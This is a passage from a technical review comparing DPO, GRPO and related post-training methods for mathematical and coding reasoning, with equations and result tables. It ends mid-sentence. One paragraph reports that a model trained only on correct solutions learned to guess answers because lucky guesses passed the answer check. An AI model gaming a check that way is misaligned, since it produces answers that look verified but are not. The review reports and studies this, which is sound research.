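For a solution of 100 tokens, the DPO term initially pushes the correct solution's log-probability up and the incorrect one's down, each with a weight of 0.05, and the SFT term adds 0.01 to the upward push. The DPO weight shrinks as the correct solution's implicit reward rises relative to the incorrect one's, but the SFT weight stays the same. Once the correct solution's implicit reward is more than 2.2 higher, the SFT term provides most of the upward push.

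Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The human-written solution also counted as correct. Ten pairs per problem gave between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs after filtering.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the correct solutions in the pairs | 65.2% |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
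| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss raised the score by 11.3 points on the same pairs. Doing SFT first didn't help, so it has to continue during DPO. Under DPO alone, the correct solutions became less probable, especially when training started from the SFT model, whereas with the SFT term they became more probable. The gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened in every case, so the gap alone wouldn't have shown in which runs the correct solutions were becoming less probable.

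The incorrect solutions were useful too, since SFT on the correct ones alone reached only 65.2%. SFT on the correct solutions also raised the log-probability of the incorrect ones nearly to that of the correct ones. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) attributes this "pull-up" effect to the text that correct and incorrect solutions share.

Three more rounds with newly sampled pairs raised accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6%, though the last round added only half a percentage point. A single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds, so the extra data explains only part of the second round's gain.

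DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects the correct solution in another way. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever that solution becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)-\beta\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^+\mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

In the earlier pair, the correct solution's log-probability fell by 3 and the incorrect one's by 13, which gives a loss of 0.313 under ordinary DPO. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty is 1.5, which lowers the margin from 1.0 to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.974. This is higher than the starting loss of 0.693, so the model can't reduce its loss by making both solutions less likely in this way.

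Some evidence suggests that DPO-Positive works better than ordinary DPO, but it is not conclusive. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 other preference losses on the same GSM8K pairs, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and five runs of each. DPO averaged 49.8% and DPO-Positive 53.6%. ORPO, which combines SFT on the correct solution with a penalty on the incorrect one and needs no reference model, scored highest at 53.9%. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and Li concludes that ordinary DPO is good enough.

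But a test that can't confirm a gain of about four points is also weak evidence against one. The two best losses both directly help keep the correct solution's probability up, as we would expect from the theory of displacement.

Lin and Han change the loss more thoroughly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro fix wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B with as few changes as possible, which gave about 4,000 pairs. They compared several losses by average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 46.8%. DPO reached only 46.9%, SFT on the corrected solutions 50.5%, and yes/no classification of the implicit reward 51.5%. Jung and colleagues' version of this classification, which first subtracts a constant from the reward, reached 52.1%.

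This is probably because the classification loss depends on each solution's own score, not just on the gap between the two scores. Late in Lin and Han's DPO run, the implicit reward of the correct solutions stopped growing steadily, while that of the incorrect ones dropped sharply. Jung and colleagues had found that the plain classification loss did worse than DPO on chat, so the best loss seems to depend on the task.

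These pairs differ somewhat from a generator's own correct and incorrect solutions, because the corrections came from a stronger model and could teach the generator something new. DPO did raise the score on a test based on the board game Connect 4 from 10.9% to 31.8%, and it slightly improved general instruction following, which SFT made worse.

Researchers are also trying to prevent displacement by replacing the KL divergence behind DPO, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). Adding the SFT term remains the simplest option. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a loss with such a term and largely avoided the fall in the preferred responses' probability, but it had no run without the term for comparison.

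### Pairs built at a critical step

Another approach keeps the DPO loss but chooses the pairs differently. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on growing amounts of this data. They then measured other training methods by how many more problems SFT would need to match them.

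Setlur and colleagues found that RFT on a model's own correct solutions matched SFT on twice as many problems. Standard DPO, which pairs whole correct and incorrect solutions, didn't improve on SFT even after they tuned $\beta$, and its performance didn't improve as they added problems. DPO on pairs built around a critical step matched SFT on eight times as many problems.

An eightfold saving in data corresponds to a more modest gain in accuracy. Under SFT, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of training problems. At those rates, eight times as much data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

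A 7-billion-parameter model's own solutions were, a little surprisingly, better training data than GPT-4's. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions (RFT) led by more than a point. Setlur and colleagues found that the pretrained model already gave solutions like its own a higher probability, and suggest that such solutions are easier to learn from without memorising them.

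When Setlur and colleagues used RFT with more and more correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They blame useless or wrong steps that the answer check can't detect. In one problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. A solution with the correct answer, that she still needs 5 dollars, includes the step "the total amount of money Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200" but never uses the 200. SFT on this solution teaches the model to write that step too. When they deliberately added more such steps to correct solutions, RFT produced a worse model than SFT had.

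Standard DPO has the same weakness for both solutions in a pair. Except for text that the two solutions share, it favours every step of the correct solution, including Betty's 200, and disfavours every step of the incorrect one, including the sound steps.

Setlur and colleagues find the critical step using the method from *Self-Explore*. They have the SFT model finish a wrong solution several times from each of its steps, much as Math-Shepherd does to label steps. The first step with the lowest success rate is the "first pit", from which the model usually can't recover.

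Suppose a wrong solution to Dean's problem treats the mother's gift as money spent. The success rates below are invented.

| Last step kept | One continuation succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 2 = 12 | 20% | 67% |
| 5 × 1 = 5 | 25% | 76% |
| 12 + 5 = 17 | 30% | 83% |
| 17 + 10 = 27 spent | 0% | 0% |
| 28 − 27 = 1 left | 0% | 0% |

The pit is the fourth step. The rejected response ends there, so training doesn't penalise the subtraction that follows, which is correct in itself. Setlur and colleagues use the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, partly because this chance is easier to estimate reliably when most steps are recoverable.

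The estimate still depends on the number of samples. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) calls a partial solution survivable if any sampled continuation reaches the right answer. If the true success rate is 5%, all ten of ten sampled continuations will fail about 60% of the time, and a recoverable step will look like a pit.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues examined eight wrong solutions per problem. With five steps per solution and five continuations per step, that makes 200 continuations per problem. The method therefore needs fewer problems and fewer calls to a stronger model, but not necessarily less compute.

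### Why this amounts to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning terms, the success rate after a step is the step's Q-value. The step's advantage, $A$, is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. In the table, based on single continuations, "12 + 5 = 17" has an advantage of +0.05 and "17 + 10 = 27" has an advantage of −0.30.

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs has the same best model as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. In that method, the model samples steps $a$ from partial solutions $s$ and then does SFT on all of them, with a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$ on each. For a single partial solution, the objective is

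$$\max_\pi\;\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

An objective of this form is at its maximum when $\pi$ is proportional to the numbers that multiply the logarithms:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is the optimal model from the derivation of DPO, with the advantage in place of the reward. DPO learns this model if both steps in each pair continue the same partial solution, and if the step with the higher advantage is preferred as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

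Suppose that the generator has just written "12 + 5 = 17" and has three possible next steps. With $\beta=0.5$, the update looks like this:

| Next step | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 − 17 = 11 | 60% | 35% | +0.05 | 1.11 | 57% |
| 28 + 10 = 38 | 10% | 90% | +0.60 | 3.32 | 29% |
| 17 + 10 = 27 | 30% | 0% | −0.30 | 0.55 | 14% |

If nothing else changes, the chance of solving the problem from here rises from 30% to 46%. The first step is true but becomes slightly less probable, because this generator often stops at 11. Adding the gift first avoids that mistake, so the probability of that step nearly triples. An ordinary answer check can't distinguish the two steps, since both appear in correct solutions.

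The practical method only approximates the theorem, because its preferred response is a complete correct solution, which needn't begin the same way as the rejected one. When it doesn't, DPO can still lower the probability of sound steps before the pit. Setlur and colleagues also looked for steps with low success rates in correct solutions, such as Betty's 200, and used the solution up to that step as a rejected response. This brought the method closer to the theory and reduced errors on MATH at every data size they tried.

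The advantages also have to be informative. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a puzzle where a model must find a path through a star-shaped network and the hard move is the first one out of the centre. Step-level DPO worked when it started from an SFT model that had stopped training early, but gave no benefit when the model had trained for too long. The overtrained model had memorised the training puzzles, so almost all its continuations succeeded and the advantages no longer identified the hard move. This is a good reason to stop SFT early before using a model to find critical steps.

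### Newer evidence from small and large models

Setlur and colleagues' models are old, and later work has looked for ways to use step-level information with less compute. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every step of ten eight-step solutions to each of 10,000 problems takes 800,000 rounds of sampling. In SAPO, a verifier scores every step, and the largest drop in score marks the likely first error. The generator then writes continuations from just before and just after that step. If only the continuations from before the step can succeed, the verifier was right. If both can succeed, the step was sound, and if neither can, the error came earlier. The corrected labels go into the verifier's training data. This took between a third and a half of the compute and time needed to sample from every step.

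SAPO's generator doesn't train on pairs that split at the error. The verifier ranks whole solutions by their average step score, and the generator learns from the ranking with ORPO. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds with small models and compared the results with other methods on GSM8K:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 37.8% | 26.3% | 45.3% |
| RFT, then DPO | 8.3% | 23.9% | 41.0% |
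| RFT with repeated sampling | 40.8% | 29.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO with SFT term | 41.6% | 29.3% | 45.4% |
| GRPO after SFT | 46.2% | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| SAPO | 41.6% | 34.2% | 49.7% |

DPO after RFT made all three models worse, and the smallest model's performance collapsed. Poor training settings might partly explain a collapse that severe, but it is consistent with the older results. Adding the SFT term to the DPO loss avoided the damage on GSM8K, but not in every test. Gemma scored 12.0% with the combined loss on MATH, which none of the methods trained on, compared with 22.1% with RFT.

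SAPO did best on two of the three models. It beat RFT with repeated sampling by about one point on Qwen and Gemma and five on Llama. The two methods differ in both loss and verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step labels contributed.

Model size seems to matter for ordinary DPO too. In Li's experiments with Qwen2.5, SFT on human-written solutions beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, 54.4% to 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO beat SFT, 83.9% to 76.4%, and SFT barely improved on the untrained model's 75.8%. Some of the difference at 7 billion is due to answer format, since the SFT model gained 3.9 points when its answers were read more leniently. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within about half a point of each other whatever the training method, so training on GSM8K pairs may have taught them little that applies to harder problems.

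Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, give a clearer picture of what DPO adds to a capable generator. Their models translate problems into formal logic, run a solver called Z3 on the result and revise their work over several turns. SFT uses attempts that reached the right answer with a sound formal argument. DPO then pairs these with attempts that failed or had weak formal support. Ganguly and colleagues sampled four attempts at each of 7,254 problems:

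| Model | Training | Average accuracy | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

DPO mostly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve sometimes. The 4-billion-parameter DPO model solved 25 problems that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model never did. There was little room to solve new problems here, because at least one of four attempts was already correct on nearly every problem. But the pattern was the same on five harder benchmarks, where DPO raised the share of problems with four correct attempts from 40.9% to 43.9% and the share with at least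 one from 71.5% to 71.8%.

On those harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues also continued training the SFT model with SFT, using as much compute as DPO. The resulting model got all four attempts right on 44.0% of problems, about the same as DPO, but it solved only 70.0% at least once, and its average accuracy was 59.1% against DPO's 60.3%. So the gain in consistency may come as much from further training on good solutions as from training on incorrect ones, while DPO seems slightly better at preserving the range of problems a model can solve.

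More consistency is useful when a system gives a single answer, but it can leave a verifier with less to choose from. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO that wrote three nearly identical solutions to a geometry problem. All three ended in 1/4, but the answer was 1/2, so neither voting nor best-of-k could find it. A version trained to explore more varied solutions produced 1/2 among its candidates. This is one hand-picked case, but it is a good reason to measure pass@k as well as pass@1 after DPO if a verifier will choose among the generator's solutions.

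## Sampling fresh pairs during training: from DPO to reinforcement learning

Preference pairs go out of date as a generator trains on them. Suppose a generator has learned to add the mother's 10 dollars in Dean's problem, but now sometimes adds them twice. The rejected solutions in the old pairs all stop at 11 dollars, so the pairs don't teach it to avoid the new mistake. Sampling new solutions during training fixes this and brings DPO close to reinforcement learning, where a generator learns from its own recent attempts.

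The best-known reinforcement learning method for reasoning is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model.

### GRPO on a single problem

GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each a reward $r$, here 1 if the solution passes the answer check and 0 if it fails. Each solution then gets a weight, called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

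$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A training step pushes each solution's log-probability up or down in proportion to its weight. The weights sum to +6.9 for the four correct solutions and −6.9 for the twelve incorrect ones.

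For a success rate of $p$, Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that correct solutions get a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and incorrect ones $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer outcome therefore gets the weight that is larger in magnitude, whether it is a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one. With 12 of 16 correct, the weights would be +0.58 and −1.73. If all 16 solutions are correct or all are incorrect, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, which would also yield no preference pairs.

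PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, trains a separate model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of solutions, so after the first update, the solutions come from a slightly older version of the generator. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older version. It also clips this ratio, so it stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct solution once that probability has risen by a set proportion, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in an incorrect solution once it has fallen by a set proportion. GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

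Two popular variants of GRPO use the standard deviation differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which would make the weights in the example +0.75 and −0.25, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

### What GRPO and DPO have in common

We can rewrite GRPO's update as a sum over pairs. Take a group with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ incorrect solutions, and ignore clipping, the KL penalty and any division by solution length. For newly sampled solutions, the direction of the update is

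$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i,j}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j^-\mid x)\big]$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that is correct. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a similar pairwise form with clipping included. DPO, averaged over the same pairs, gives

$$\frac{\beta}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(b_j-a_i)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j^-\mid x)\big]$$

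where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the implicit rewards of the correct and incorrect solutions. The brackets are identical. Both methods raise the correct solution in every pair and lower the incorrect one.

When the generator is still identical to the reference model, all the implicit rewards are zero and $\sigma(b_j-a_i)$ is 0.5 for every pair. The two updates for this problem then point in the same direction and differ only in size, which is 0.433 for GRPO and 0.05 for DPO with $\beta=0.1$. A different learning rate could make up for that difference.

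GRPO stops matching DPO once the generator has moved away from the reference model. Suppose a correct solution's implicit reward is 2 above that of one incorrect solution and 1 below that of another. DPO gives these pairs weights of 0.12 and 0.73, while GRPO weights them equally. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO and GRPO share the same pairwise directions, and presents DPO as an alternative that takes less compute. This doesn't make the two methods interchangeable, because weighting the same directions differently can change the direction of their sum.

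The methods also weight problems differently. GRPO scales a problem's weight by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of sampled solutions that are correct. This factor is 0.5 when 8 of 16 solutions are correct and 0.24 when only one is. DPO with one pair per problem initially gives both problems the same weight.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of solutions | Any model, often before training starts | The current generator or a slightly older version |
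| Weight of a pair | Falls as the correct solution gains on the incorrect one | Depends only on the group's success rate |
| Reference model | Part of each solution's score | Used in a separate penalty, which is optional |

Mroueh's analysis makes the reference model's role clearer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model for one round of GRPO has the same form as the one in the derivation of DPO, with the advantage in place of the reward. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new success rate satisfies

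$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{1/\left(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of the generator that wrote the solutions. If it starts at 25% and $\beta=1$, one ideal round raises it to 77%, and further rounds bring it to about 81%, where it stays. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect when the labels are certain. DPO on certain labels has no such stopping point, because its best-fitting reward gap is infinite. In practice, though, researchers often make GRPO's penalty very small or remove it for reasoning tasks, which leaves no reference model at all.

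### The claim that GRPO is secretly DPO

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of equivalence. It defines a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones, with any coefficients. Both DPO and GRPO fit this broad definition, but *ReNCE* (2026) objects that it doesn't specify any particular objective.

The paper's explanation of why comparing solutions helps is more useful. A gradient estimate based on a few sampled solutions is noisy, and much of the noise comes from text that correct and incorrect solutions share. Subtracting one solution's gradient from the other's removes some of this noise. If the two gradients have a correlation of $\rho$, subtraction with the best scaling reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ of its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, 36% would remain.

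This led Wu and colleagues to try GRPO with only two solutions per problem. If only one is correct, it gets a weight of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise the program skips the problem. Two solutions give a poor estimate of the success rate $p$, but the errors average out over many groups. A correct solution counts only when its partner is wrong, so its average weight is $1-p$, and an incorrect solution's average weight is $-p$. At a success rate of 25%, these are 0.75 and −0.25, the same as in Dr. GRPO.

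Groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need an accurate estimate of each problem's success rate. Groups of two also make GRPO most similar to DPO in practice. If DPO samples a new pair for every update and resets the reference model to the current generator each time, both methods raise the probability of one solution and lower that of the other, with equal weight on each. DPO on a fixed set of pairs differs from this in both its data and how it weights each pair.

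By contrast, the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places DPO outside the policy-gradient family, to which GRPO belongs, because DPO doesn't sample from the current model and so can't explore. This is a fair description of DPO on fixed pairs, but the same loss can also be applied to new pairs sampled from the current model during training.

GRPO's equal weights may be a weakness. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every correct solution in a group the same credit, whether it is far more or far less probable than the incorrect ones. GRPO also compares clipped probability ratios, which, like DPO's log-ratio, can improve without making a correct solution more probable than an incorrect one.

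The paper's alternative, ConSPO, scores each solution by its average log-probability per token and compares each correct solution with all the incorrect ones in its group. Much as in DPO, the updates are larger when an incorrect solution scores close to or above the correct one. With a small distilled Qwen model, ConSPO averaged 44.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, 42.8% for the best other GRPO variant and 33.5% before training. ConSPO also adds a margin that grows during training, so the gain can't all be attributed to the weighting, but it suggests that focusing on poorly separated solutions helps.

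### Fresh samples or a different loss

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much the loss matters by changing it while keeping the source of the solutions the same, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran DPO with pairs from the starting model only and, in separate runs, with pairs from a copy of the generator updated every 100 training steps, every 10 steps or every step. They ran GRPO only with solutions from the current generator. The table gives average accuracy over 50 solutions to each problem.

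| Training | Generator copy updated | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Fixed pairs raised the MATH-500 score by 6.3 points, and refreshing them every 100 steps added another 5.2. DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 points when both used solutions from the current generator. The standard errors on MATH-500 are a little over one point, so the four runs with refreshed solutions are too close to rank. On NuminaMath, where the standard errors are about half a point, all four beat fixed pairs by at least 2.4 points. The AMC23 results are too noisy to add much.

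Fresh data therefore mattered far more than the choice of loss. This fits the mathematics above, since DPO and GRPO make similar updates when the generator is still close to the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding GRPO's loss to a version of DPO that used all possible pairs, and again found no substantial difference.

It is a little surprising that solutions up to 100 steps old worked so well. The generator presumably changes slowly enough that it still makes most of the same mistakes. Using old solutions lets a separate group of processors write many in parallel without waiting for each update. The experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would tolerate old solutions equally well. Yao et al. argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that a close relative of GRPO can learn from other models' solutions if researchers limit the size of the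 updates and choose the data carefully.

Part of the 5-point gain over DPO on fixed pairs may come from updating the reference model rather than from fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator in some runs. When they left it fixed during online DPO, solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell.

Adding SFT on the correct solutions had greatly improved DPO in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, but it didn't help here because the correct solutions never lost much probability. Fresh sampling may limit the harm from likelihood displacement. If the lost probability goes to a new mistake, that mistake will appear in later samples, and training can then lower its probability.

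The main limitation is that all the runs started from one model. *ReNCE* calls the wider evidence on online DPO and GRPO inconclusive, partly because neither method reached 60% on MATH-500 in this experiment. It also proposes another contrastive method and reports that this method beats online DPO, so a better loss may still help. The results also don't show whether DPO and GRPO would stay level over much longer training.

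*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called POLPO to programming. POLPO uses DPO's implicit reward to rank a whole group of new solutions. For a group with a single pair, the loss is the same as DPO's. For larger groups, it is the negative log of the probability that all the known comparisons hold at once. For example, if one correct and two incorrect solutions have equal scores, the correct one has a 1 in 3 chance of ranking first. Two separate DPO comparisons would give a 1 in 4 chance, because they treat the comparisons as independent.

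POLPO can also use partial success. It ranks one program above another if the first passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If each program passes a test that the other fails, the method leaves them unranked.

Yamashita and colleagues tested this on a small program-writing task with 60 tests. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. GRPO did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples when it rewarded only fully correct programs. The POLPO loss also failed when it had only the same all-or-nothing labels, because neither method could learn anything until the model happened to sample a correct program.

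The choice of loss made some difference when the labels counted how many tests each program passed. On the hardest version of the task, POLPO reached 90% in three of five runs and GRPO in one. But the biggest improvement came from recording which tests each program passed.

### Learning from only correct or only incorrect solutions

Training on fresh samples can reduce the entropy of the generator's predictions. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO, so the generator's solutions were probably becoming more alike. To find out whether learning from correct or incorrect solutions causes this, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained on each separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

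They used the 7,500 training problems in MATH and sampled 8 solutions to each. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered that of incorrect ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
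| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on correct solutions alone greatly improved pass@1 but reduced the range of problems the model could solve. On MATH, the trained model already scored below the untrained one at four samples per problem. Training on incorrect solutions alone gave almost the same pass@1 as GRPO and matched or beat the untrained model at every number of samples up to 256.

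The gains from incorrect-only training at 256 samples are small. It equalled the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, and its lead on AIME was two problems out of 30. The more important result, at least if a verifier will choose among the solutions, is that it avoided the declines caused by the other methods.

We can explain these results by looking at a single token. A model first computes a score for every token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is Dean's solution up to "28 − 17 = 11", and the model has four ways to continue. Write $\pi_y$ for the probability of the sampled token and $\pi_v$ for that of another token. Under the loss in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a correct solution pushes the sampled token's logit up in proportion to $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ and every other logit down in proportion to $\pi_v\pi_y$. An incorrect solution reverses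 the signs. If we treat each continuation as one token, the pushes are:

| Next token | Probability | After a correct solution that adds the 10 | After an incorrect solution that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 10 dollars | 30% | +0.210 | +0.180 |
| Stop and answer 11 | 60% | −0.180 | −0.240 |
| Check the earlier steps | 9% | −0.027 | +0.054 |
| Something irrelevant | 1% | −0.003 | +0.006 |

Both updates favour adding the 10 dollars. But learning from the correct solution also lowers the probability of "check the earlier steps", which could have led to the right answer too. Many such updates concentrate probability on the solutions that the model happened to sample. Learning from the incorrect solution raises the probability of all the alternatives, most of all those that were already likely.

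When GRPO uses newly sampled solutions, each push, before weighting by the advantage, is these numbers divided by the sampled token's probability. Dividing keeps the directions the same but gives rare tokens more influence.

Incorrect-only training also does little damage to the model's ordinary language. A wrong solution contains many good tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as the second half of a common phrase. At a probability of 99%, the factor $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ is only about 0.01, so the update is small. Updates for a problem also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on it, whereas correct-only training keeps reinforcing solutions the model already prefers.

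All this depends on the model having good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's mode for writing a long chain of reasoning before answering. Incorrect-only training then raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with that mode on. Training on mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had, while correct-only training failed to do so.

Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the correct solutions but giving them a tenth of the weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way solved 76.6% of MATH problems with one sample and 96.7% with 256. This kept nearly all of the accuracy with many samples without lowering single-sample accuracy.

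### Why both kinds are usually needed

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got less encouraging results. They compared training on each half alone with DAPO, which trains on both. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, either half alone raised the training reward, but using both raised it more. On a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, either half alone made the model worse.

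When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on only correct solutions, it learned to guess answers without working through the steps. Lucky guesses pass the answer check, so training reinforced guessing. With only incorrect solutions, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. A likely reason is that when all the plausible continuations lead to wrong answers, training makes each one less likely in turn until mostly implausible ones are left, with nothing to pull the model back towards a good solution.

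Tang and colleagues therefore limit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion to certain models. Even on the Qwen2.5 model, incorrect-only training matched DAPO only when the model had 32 attempts. The two studies agree about diversity, though. Training on correct solutions reduced entropy and shortened responses, while training on incorrect ones kept entropy high and lengthened responses.

Giving incorrect solutions more weight still seems to help if the correct ones are kept in training. Tang and colleagues varied the weights on the Qwen2.5 model and found that the ratio between them mattered, not their absolute size. Giving correct solutions half the weight of incorrect ones did best on validation problems. Zhu and colleagues' version, which gives correct solutions a tenth of the weight, beat DAPO on all three models, with averages on five reasoning benchmarks of 37.4% against 36.3%, 45.3% against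 44.1%, and 60.9% against 60.1%.

Tang and colleagues did better by weighting individual tokens differently. Their method, A3PO, gives more weight to unlikely tokens in correct solutions and to likely tokens in incorrect ones. Both changes preserve variety, because they increase the probability of good steps that the model rarely takes and reduce the probability of bad steps that it takes with confidence. The extra weight fades during training because training collapsed when it was kept for too long. A3PO averaged 40.4%, 48.7% and 63.4% on the three models.

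### When only failures are reliable

Training on incorrect solutions is most attractive when the checks can't confirm that a solution is correct. With a short list of unit tests, for example, only failures are conclusive. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance on solutions by Qwen3-4B:

| Problems | Check | Accepted solutions that are wrong | Wrong solutions that the check rejects |
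|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | The model looks for errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Every rejection by the tests and constraints was right, as were 95.8% of the model's own rejections. But if GRPO treats every accepted solution as correct, it will often reinforce wrong ones. On TACO, nearly two thirds of the solutions it reinforces would be wrong.

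Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) learns only from the rejected solutions. Its loss for a rejected solution $y$ is

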